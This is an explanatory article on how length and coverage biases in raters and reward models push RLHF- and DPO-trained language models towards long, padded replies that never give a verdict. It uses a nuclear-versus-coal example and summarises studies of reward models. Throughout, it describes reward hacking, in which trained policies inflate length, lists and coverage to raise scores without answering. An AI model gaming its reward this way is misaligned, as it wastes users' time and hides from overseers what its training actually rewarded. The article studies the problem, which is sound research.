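# How length and coverage biases in reward models can favour padded non-answers

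## What is a padded non-answer, and how does training reward an answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text. That alone does not make them good at answering questions, so developers train them further on judgements, some made by people and the rest by other AI models, of which reply to a prompt is better. A weakness of this method is that the trained model will produce more of whatever the judges like. If they like replies that are long or mention many relevant points, the model may learn to write at length even where a short reply would serve the reader better. At worst it produces a *padded non-answer*, a long reply that lists considerations but never reaches a conclusion, although the user asked for one and the evidence supports one.

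Take the question "Is nuclear power safer than coal, per unit of electricity?" A model might reply in any of four ways.

### Four replies

Reply A gives a verdict and its main reason in about 60 words:

> Yes, nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. Counting accidents and air pollution, the rates are roughly 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear and about 25 for coal. The main reason is that fine particles from coal plants kill people every year in normal operation, while nuclear deaths come almost entirely from rare accidents. Nuclear's death rate is still lower when Chernobyl and Fukushima are included.

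Reply B is about 350 words long. It begins with the remark that energy safety is a complex topic, then has two or three sentences each on accidents, air pollution, mining, radioactive waste, the age of the plants, regulation and climate change. A typical sentence is "Coal plants affect air quality, which has consequences for public health." The last line is "Ultimately, which source is safer depends on many factors."

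Reply C is an open refusal in 20 words:

> I won't compare the safety of energy sources. For questions like this, please consult an energy expert or official statistics.

Reply D is as long as B and repeats B's considerations almost word for word. Only its first and last sentences differ from B's, and they give A's verdict and A's reason.

B has few factual errors apart from its last line, but it lacks a *verdict*, the part of a reply that answers what the user asked. B and D match in *length* and in *coverage*, the number of relevant points a reply mentions, whether or not it uses them to answer the question. Comparing B with D therefore isolates the verdict, and comparing A with D isolates the extra material.

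Vagueness and hedging are often confused with these properties. *Vagueness* means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. B is vague, but if it included the death rates and the toll of each accident and kept the same last line, it would be specific and still give no verdict. A *hedge* is an explicit expression of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure of the exact figures, but". An answer can hedge and still give a good verdict. B hardly hedges at all, and it states flatly that the matter depends on many factors. C also gives no verdict, but its reader knows within seconds to look elsewhere, while B's reader takes a minute or more to find that out.

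Replies like B turned up early in preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could accurately predict this, listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density, and gave possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. The researchers' own answer was that the pumpkin would probably explode. They chose the prompt to show the fault, so the example doesn't show how common it was.

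### Is the verdict right?

B only counts as a failure if the evidence supports A, so the figures need checking. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives 24.62 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and about 0.03 for nuclear. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.) The nuclear figure is 433 deaths from Chernobyl plus 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants generated between 1965 and 2021. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths were from the stress of evacuation.

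Researchers have disputed the Chernobyl death toll for decades. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* lists older estimates from 4,000 to 60,000. Using 60,000 in the same calculation raises the nuclear rate to about 0.64, which still leaves coal 38 times as deadly. A separate table by Gohlke, Hrynkow and Portier (2008), in *Health, Economy, and Environment*, gives 0.074 for nuclear, well inside that range. Their coal figure is also exactly 24.62, so it presumably comes from the same European estimates and adds no independent support.

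The coal figure is the less certain of the two. In May 2026 Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) still took its fossil-fuel rates from a 2007 study of European plants with good pollution controls. For the world as a whole, Our World in Data argues that more recent research on air pollution implies 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. Cleaner plants cause fewer deaths. In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) attributed 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. The annual toll averaged more than 43,000 up to 2007 and fell to 1,600 in 2020, as plants installed scrubbers or closed. Cleaner burning explains only part of this 27-fold drop, and the European rate already assumes decent controls. But even dividing that rate by 27 leaves coal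 at about 0.9 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is more than the nuclear rate with the highest Chernobyl estimate included. A's verdict therefore holds even when the assumptions favour coal.

For slightly different questions, however, a balanced reply is the right one. If a user asks whether nuclear is safer than wind or solar, "the evidence does not decide" is a correct verdict, because Our World in Data notes that the three death rates are so close that their uncertainties probably overlap. A user might also ask whether a steady toll from smoke is worse than a small chance of having to evacuate a city. Because that question is about values, a reply that sets out what people weigh and leaves the choice to the reader is a good answer.

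Neither excuse applies to B. The user specified the measure, the difference on that measure is enormous, and B gives no reason to think that any of its factors would reverse the order. "It depends" can be an answer when the reply states what it depends on and which way each case comes out. "Safer" could reasonably cover waste and weapons proliferation as well as deaths, but that calls for a qualified verdict ("on deaths, clearly yes; on waste, here is the difficulty"), which B doesn't give either.

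### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Developers now add another kind of training for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. No simple program can check whether an account of energy safety is good, so the training signal for questions like this still comes from the judgement of a person or a model.

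Reward models are trained on *preference pairs*, each made up of two replies to one prompt and a label for which was better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine replies per prompt. Ranking four replies yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Each label records only which reply the rater preferred. One rater may pick a reply because it explains more and another because it merely looks thorough, but their labels will be identical.

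To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets

P(1 beats 2) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities the same. If raters chose B over A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting lead for B would be about 0.4.

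The *reward model* produces these scores. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply. For each pair, training computes the penalty −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen reply scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that no rater has read. To do so, it has to rely on features that tended to accompany the chosen replies, and length may well be one of them. The data cannot rule this out, because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters to quality.

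Next comes the *policy*, the usual name for the language model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt and y the reply. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for having such a price: the reward model is accurate only on replies similar to those it learned from, and without a constraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

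policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the score r, so when β is small, even a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in probability. The formula has no separate term for whether the reply answers the question, so training rewards a verdict only as much as the verdict adds to r.

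Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N replies and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Ties aside, each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the selected reply should outscore a fresh one in about N out of N + 1 cases. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rate is at most N/(N + 1), or 94% for 16 draws, and that selection moves the output away from the reference by a divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 draws. This makes best-of-N a convenient way to test a reward model. If the 16 draws on the nuclear question include some like A and some like B, the selected reply shows which kind the reward model scores higher.

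*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so the last term cancels. This leaves a penalty that contains only the policy and the reference model. Training on it raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, taking larger steps when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. This procedure is much simpler, but it does not protect against biased raters, because their labels now act on the policy directly.

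Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to compare or grade replies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases.

A *checklist reward* uses a list of criteria, or rubric, that is often specific to one prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is computed from these marks. B's score therefore depends on whether the rubric includes "states which source is safer" and how much weight that criterion has.

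### The chain of claims

The case against this kind of training rests on four claims. First, raters favour longer replies more than the content justifies (*length bias*). Second, reward models and the optimisation that follows amplify that preference. Third, replies earn reward for covering more points even when they never use those points to reach a verdict. Fourth, policies respond by padding. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a bias in the raters could weaken in the reward model, and a bias in the reward model could be too small to change what the policy writes.

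A bias towards length or coverage favours D exactly as much as B. It can explain why a model stops writing A, but not why it would leave the verdict out. An example in Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* fits this. It compares two replies to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", from versions of the open model Tülu 3 before and after preference training. The later reply is longer and full of headings and lists, but contains much the same information. Both replies answer the question, so the change is from something like A towards something like D.

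For training to turn D into B, the verdict must lose reward or earn too little for training to preserve it. This could happen if raters who disagree with a verdict mark it down while nobody objects to "it depends". Ouyang and colleagues suspected a different cause in the pumpkin example. They had instructed their labellers to reward epistemic humility, so the labellers may have tended to prefer replies that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

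## Do people rate longer answers higher?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it listed verbosity among the model's known faults. OpenAI (2022) attributed this partly to the people who ranked replies for its reward model, saying that "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". It also blamed over-optimisation, which means training a policy so hard against a reward model that the policy exploits the reward model's errors. The announcement gave no figures for the trainers' preferences.

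### Summaries of Reddit posts

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Hired labellers provided the preferences by choosing between pairs of summaries. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the benchmark summaries, which Reddit users had written of their own posts.

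To find out how much of the models' success was due to length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from the source of each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero predicts the choice between summaries of equal length. This adjustment cut the largest model's win rate against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over one of the same size that had learned only from example summaries. So the labellers did favour longer summaries, but most of the improvement remained after the adjustment.

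The researchers also looked at pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries, so that neither came from a better model. Always picking the longer summary matched an individual labeller's choice 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Two labellers agreed with each other 60% to 71% of the time.

### How often the longer reply wins

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) computed the same statistic for three commonly used datasets of chatbot replies. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. The Stack Exchange data pairs answers to technical questions and treats the one with more upvotes as better. In the third dataset, RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The other reply counts as the preferred one, without any human judgement.

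In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) looked for plain-language rules that reproduce people's choices. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply each rule to thousands of pairs of replies and counted how often its choice matched the person's. One rule was to select the reply that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models; on PRISM, a dataset of conversations, many about values and controversies, with people from 75 countries; and on AlpacaEval, a smaller set of human comparisons.

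| Dataset | What decided the preference | What decided which reply was longer | Longer reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Human raters | GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Hired labellers | Length count | 54–57% |
| WebGPT | Human raters | Length count | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | GPT-4o-mini | 57.1% |
| PRISM | Study participants | GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | Length count | 59.6% |
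| RLCD | Instructions to the model | Length count | 63.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's judgments of what is "overly lengthy" may not match word counts. For PRISM, the researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, so few replies can have been too long in any ordinary sense, and the rule probably amounted to picking the longer reply.

### How weak a signal is 57%?

For any single pair, 57% is close to useless. A coin would match half the votes, and the length rule gets only seven more right in every hundred. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, puts this on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement):

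κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.571 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.14

The Chatbot Arena figure could arise if length alone decided one vote in seven and had no effect on the rest, or if length had a slight influence on every vote. In the second case, the longer reply would have a score about 0.29 higher in the Bradley-Terry model.

But no rule could match every human vote, because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all pairs were equally noisy, this would mean that people choose the reply they usually favour 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a perfect model of their taste would then match only 80% of their votes. The 57% matched by length would cover 7 of the 30 percentage points between chance and that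 limit, which makes it look less negligible, though this is a rough calculation from a small sample on a different task.

The figure is not due to chance, since the standard error across 5,115 Arena votes is about 0.7 points. However, it does not reflect how much the replies differ in length, because a reply that is three words longer counts the same as one that is three times as long.

### Newer data

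*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment that took the size of the length difference into account. In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned, and each typed a prompt, saw replies from four unnamed models side by side and picked a favourite. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked, so a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise similar one would have a 61% chance of being preferred. A hundred characters is a fairly large difference, since the models' first replies averaged between 262 and 355 characters. The researchers concentrated on first replies because in a longer conversation the cause could run the other way, with people talking more to a model they already like.

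In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024. An AI annotator marked which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers then calculated kappa, the agreement beyond chance between those marks and voters' choices, and multiplied it by the share of pairs in which the replies differed on the trait. Verbosity scored 0.16, which would mean voters chose the more verbose reply 58% of the time if the replies differed in verbosity in every pair. Factual correctness scored 0.11, but this doesn't show that voters cared more about length than truth, because ties lower a trait's score and both replies may have been correct in many pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found a consistent but modest tendency for chosen replies to be longer than rejected ones.

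*Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) reports the opposite result, with shorter replies winning 57.9% of the time. The data came from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, so a different kind of voter is an unlikely explanation. The difference might instead come from how ties were counted. If they were counted as wins for shorter replies, longer replies could have won more of the decided contests and still show a win rate of only 42.1%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this result is weak evidence that people prefer shorter replies.

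There is better evidence that some people sometimes rate longer answers higher. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 pairs in which PRISM participants born in one region had favoured Mistral-7b, and the rules that best reproduced their choices selected concise replies. For participants from another region, the rules often selected more detailed replies. Preferences also depend on the question. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work by Juneja and colleagues (2024) in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events, and complex ones only when the subject required them. An average of 57% could therefore combine a strong preference for longer answers on some questions with a preference for shorter answers on others.

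### Why might raters favour length?

OpenAI's phrase "look more comprehensive" suggests that trainers took length as a sign of completeness or effort. A rater who knows little about energy policy may see seven topics under seven headings and assume that the writer was thorough. This is plausible, but the studies above hardly test it. Stiennon and colleagues found that models with higher coverage scores also had higher overall quality scores, but their labellers could check each summary against the original post. The finding therefore shows that raters reward coverage, not that they mistake length for it.

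Raters may also lack the time or patience to check what they read. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena, suggests that some users vote without reading both replies carefully and go by length, tone or formatting. If so, people who are better at checking should favour length less. MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and an AI judge labelled each pair, offers some support for this. On the scale that gave 0.16 for Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues measured a preference for verbosity of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for the AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The experts did favour length less than the non-experts, but the gap is small, and expertise is only a proxy for careful reading.

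*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) comes closer to an experiment on attention. One group of annotators checked replies for specific errors and rated overall quality, while another group rated only overall quality. The errors correlated more strongly with the overall ratings in the first group. So what raters have to check affects what they pay attention to, though this result concerns errors, not length.

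A third possibility is that raters don't experience the extra work a long reply creates for users. Raters only compare two texts, whereas users have to find the answer and act on it. OpenAI tried to make labellers account for length when it collected judgements for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Labellers had to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its own length, and to choose the one that made better use of its budget. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on the ratings. This is encouraging, but the project also used different texts and models from the Reddit one, so the instruction may not be the only reason for the result.

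Arena visitors and the *PRISM-X* participants were real users who typed their own prompts, and they still tended to pick longer replies. But they picked straight after reading, before they could have acted on any advice. A direct test would have people rate a reply after using it, for example to make a decision or answer a colleague's question.

### Is the preference a bias?

Raters may choose longer replies because they are often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes this case, although it is about removing length bias. A thorough explanation with supporting evidence deserves a higher rating than a brief, vague one, and some users explicitly ask for detail. The correct correlation between length and preference may therefore be positive.

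The RLCD row in the table is the best argument that a length imbalance can arise without rater bias. Its figure is the highest, 63.1%, yet no raters chose between the answers. The model wrote more when it was prompted to be helpful. If helpfulness alone can produce an imbalance that large, the 57% in Chatbot Arena doesn't prove that raters were biased.

Stiennon and colleagues found a similar case with news articles. Their labellers gave an article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written highlights 5.54. The three sentences were 50% longer, and adjusting for length removed about four fifths of the gap, which is consistent with length bias. However, the researchers judged that the labellers had been reasonable after examining 20 cases in which the opening sentences were preferred by a wide margin. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of these cases and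 contained information that wasn't in the article in 10.

Raters can also prefer a shorter answer. In another test, labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared the edited versions with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% of the time when it was shorter. The gap may reflect a preference for length, or adding a missing point may improve a summary more than trimming does.

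In *PRISM-X*, people liked longer replies partly because those replies were more specific. After controlling for length, specificity was the best predictor of ratings. Each extra point for specificity on a ten-point scale went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100. Each extra point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, went with a rating 2.3 points higher, and longer replies were also more sycophantic. Committing to a clear position made no difference to a reply's rating.

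Much of this evidence comes from very short texts. The Reddit summaries ran to a few dozen words, and the first replies in *PRISM-X* to about 50 or 60, which is the length of reply A on nuclear power. An extra sentence usually adds something useful to a text that short, but this doesn't show that people would rather have 350 words than 60. For summaries of the news articles, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points for a model whose summaries averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 for the human highlights, which averaged 314. The annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* preferred longer replies only until repetition became a problem.

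### What a study would have to hold constant

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries no further information about a reply's true quality once the prompt and all the reply's other features are known. To show length bias by this definition, a study has to vary only the number of words and keep the question, claims, accuracy, verdict and formatting the same. The regression on Reddit summaries controlled only for the writer and the length, so the 5 points it removed mix bias with the value of whatever the additional words contained.

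In ordinary preference data, longer replies tend to differ from shorter ones in several ways besides length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case. The researchers had models write outputs at different levels of quality, and in 99.3% of the human comparisons the better output was also the longer one. People picked the better output 66.9% of the time, which could reflect good judgement, a taste for length or both. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which output was longer and had 12 of the annotators judge pairs again. They concluded that this still did not isolate length bias, because a longer version may contain more useful analysis and rewriting can change its quality in other ways.

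School mathematics is a cleaner test of length bias, because a correct solution stays correct whether it takes one line or several hundred words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses this to test reward models. Its standard, which is also sensible for human raters, is that length may affect a rating, but verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

Open questions have no such fixed content, so the researcher has to keep the content constant, as some experiments with deliberately lengthened replies have tried to do. For the nuclear question, the test would compare A with a 350-word version that makes only A's claims and gives the same verdict in the same format. If raters preferred the long version, that would be length bias. A preference for D over A would not establish length bias, because D's remarks on mining and waste may be useful.

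## How does a small preference for length grow during training?

A rater who picks the longer reply 57 times in 100 has only a weak preference for length, but training amplifies it. Training selects for the replies with the highest scores, and a reply can rank first by even a tiny margin.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a reward model scores each reply by its quality plus 0.004 points per word. Reply A, the short answer on nuclear power, has a quality of 2.0 and is 60 words long. Reply B, the padded non-answer, has a quality of 1.0 and is 350 words long.

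A: 2.0 + 0.004 × 60 = 2.24

B: 1.0 + 0.004 × 350 = 2.40

B's score is 0.16 higher than A's. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives B a 54% chance of winning a single comparison, a preference that would be hard to spot in a set of human votes. The best policy, however, multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β). If β is 0.1, B's odds against A grow by a factor of e^(0.16/0.1) = e^1.6, or about five, so a model that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about five times as often as A. Best-of-N selection favours B even more strongly, because the scores are fixed and A is never chosen when B is also among the draws.

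The factor is 1.4 when β is 0.5, but 55 when β is 0.04. The 57.1% figure from Chatbot Arena corresponds to a lead of 0.286 for the longer reply, so a reward model that reproduced that lead exactly would multiply the longer reply's odds by about 17 when β is 0.1.

Training would amplify a lead for A in the same way. If the length bonus were 0.003 points per word instead of 0.004, A would lead B by 0.13 and its odds against B would grow almost fourfold. Reply D has B's length and A's verdict. If its quality is also 2.0, it scores 3.40, which is 1.0 more than B, and training would multiply its odds against B by 22,000. A bonus for length alone would therefore favour B only if the model hardly ever wrote anything like D.

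### How much of the reward came from length?

Singhal and colleagues measured this growth on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, the three datasets in which they had counted how often the longer reply won. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Replies grew longer in all three settings, and on WebGPT they more than doubled in length.

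On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gained in training came from moving to longer replies. To check whether longer replies were just a by-product of better ones, the researchers sorted replies from before and after training into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each band. A policy that had learned to write better replies of a given length would score higher within the bands. The average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, which is 2% of the total.

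| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |

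The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT replies from after training were as short as those from before, which left little to compare. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a policy kept closer to the starting model. The share within bands was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack Exchange and 19% for RLCD. Stack Exchange's share may have been higher because its replies were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

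The analysis also can't separate padding from content. If the reward model scored longer replies higher because they contained more useful facts, the gain would still count as a gain from length.

### Training on length alone

The last two rows of the table come from a cruder experiment. Singhal and colleagues threw away the reward model and used this formula instead:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

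The reward depends only on a reply's length and is highest at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. Yet policies trained with it beat the starting model about as often as those trained with learned rewards.

These win rates come from AI judges rather than human raters, and the researchers warn that such judges may favour length themselves. But that bias doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight replies from the starting model, the WebGPT replies averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Since its replies were shorter but won more often, they must have differed in some other way.

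The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model is responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference model, so it incurs a large penalty, and describing more may be the way to write more with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty, the length-trained WebGPT policy wrote 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. If this explanation is right, rewarding length can bring some real improvement when replies start out very short, and the learned reward models would have added little beyond a word count.

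### Attempts to stop the growth

The researchers then tried seven changes. Four changed PPO: tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread, subtracting points for length, and leaving replies above a certain length out of training. The other three changed the reward model's data. One balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter replies were preferred equally often at each difference in length. Another added pairs that ranked a rejected reply to the prompt above a preferred reply to a different prompt, to train the reward model to favour relevance. The third kept only pairs that an earlier reward model had scored with low confidence.

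Each cell below gives the average number of tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means there is no result. For the PPO changes, this is because the reward failed to rise.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher price of moving | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
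| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long replies left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Off-topic replies added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Unsure pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No change worked everywhere, and replies still ended up longer than the starting model's in every case except balancing the Stack Exchange pairs. That change made replies shorter than the starting model's, and they beat standard PPO's 57% of the time.

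The WebGPT column has the clearest evidence of padding. Rescaling the rewards cut the average reply from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter replies still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. The extra 100 or so tokens apparently did not lead the AI judges to favour the longer replies, even though these judges may well have been biased towards length.

### Why reward models exaggerate the skew

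In the WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD datasets, the longer reply was preferred only 56% to 63% of the time. Scores from the reward models trained on them tracked length much more closely. Among eight replies to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 would mean that score rises in a straight line with length.

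To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. In most pairs with a large gap, the model scored the longer reply higher. This was also true of its confident mistakes, where people had preferred the shorter reply. It seems that length is easy to learn and most other reasons for a preference are hard, so length influences the scores more than it influenced the raters.

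Balancing the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation between length and reward for WebGPT and Stack Exchange. But it also reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy on new pairs from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even with balanced pairs, so balancing does not guarantee that a reward model's scores will be independent of length.

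*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also reported a strong correlation between score and length, although its coefficients were modest, at 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the model. The correlations did not predict which policies' replies would grow longer. With BLOOMZ, the model with the highest correlation, average length went from 502 to 513 (probably in characters, since replies could not exceed 512 tokens). With Alpaca, which had the lowest, it went from 513 to 689. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that replies can grow longer during training even when the correlation beforehand is weak.

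In the same study, the penalty for moving away from the reference model had a large effect on summary length. Summaries of Reddit posts averaged 51 tokens with the penalty set to 0.05 and 220 tokens with no penalty. GPT-4 preferred the policy with the shorter summaries, by 58% to 42%.

### Beyond the training data

A weak correlation can lead to so much growth partly because the policy doesn't stay among the replies the reward model learned from. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared the replies of trained policies with the preference data. In the Reddit summaries, preferred replies were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but after training, the summaries were twice as long. The longest passage they copied from the post also doubled, although raters had shown only a slight preference for copying.

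Training also changed formatting. In a dataset of conversations with an assistant, about 8% of replies were lists, with roughly the same rate among preferred and rejected replies. Training raised the share of lists to around 50% for several of the reward models. So a feature can spread even when the preference data shows no visible skew towards it.

The researchers had hoped that a group of reward models would be harder to exploit than a single one, so they pretrained five with different random seeds and averaged their scores. This improved the results overall, but replies still grew longer and used more lists because all five models rewarded these features. In one example the researchers printed, a real reply was long and didn't respond to the user, yet every model in the group gave it an above-average score.

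One explanation is that disagreement within a group of reward models is useful for replies close to the training data, where some models are right and others wrong. Far from that data, the models may all apply the same simple rule, such as "longer is better", well beyond where it holds.

The same process can also shrink replies. When the researchers rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short summary with no figures contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward favoured both brevity and vagueness, which often need to be measured separately.

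Wang and colleagues say that the most common form of reward hacking, which is raising the reward without achieving what the developers wanted, is exploiting style, particularly length. They also say that reward models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning have a length bias, scoring longer steps higher even if the logic is the same.

### How DPO lengthens replies without a reward model

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO is also prone to this kind of exploitation, even though it trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In the dialogues they used, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In their Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote replies about twice as long as those in the data, and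 lower values of β gave longer replies.

On the dialogues, the model's replies had almost doubled in length before it had seen a tenth of the data. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was also highest at that point, though the replies kept getting longer with further training.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues looked at the implicit reward, which is the score that DPO's formula implies for each reply. This score had little or no correlation with length on replies from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on replies that the trained policy wrote. This resembles what Eisenstein and colleagues found with ordinary reward models, and it means that a check on the original data could miss the bias.

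DPO's arithmetic may add to the problem. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

implicit reward = β × sum over tokens of log(policy / reference)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every token in two replies has become 2% more likely than under the reference model, and that β is 0.1. A reply of 60 tokens then has an implicit reward of about 0.12, and one of 350 tokens about 0.70. The longer reply gets nearly six times the reward, even though the increase per token is the same in both.

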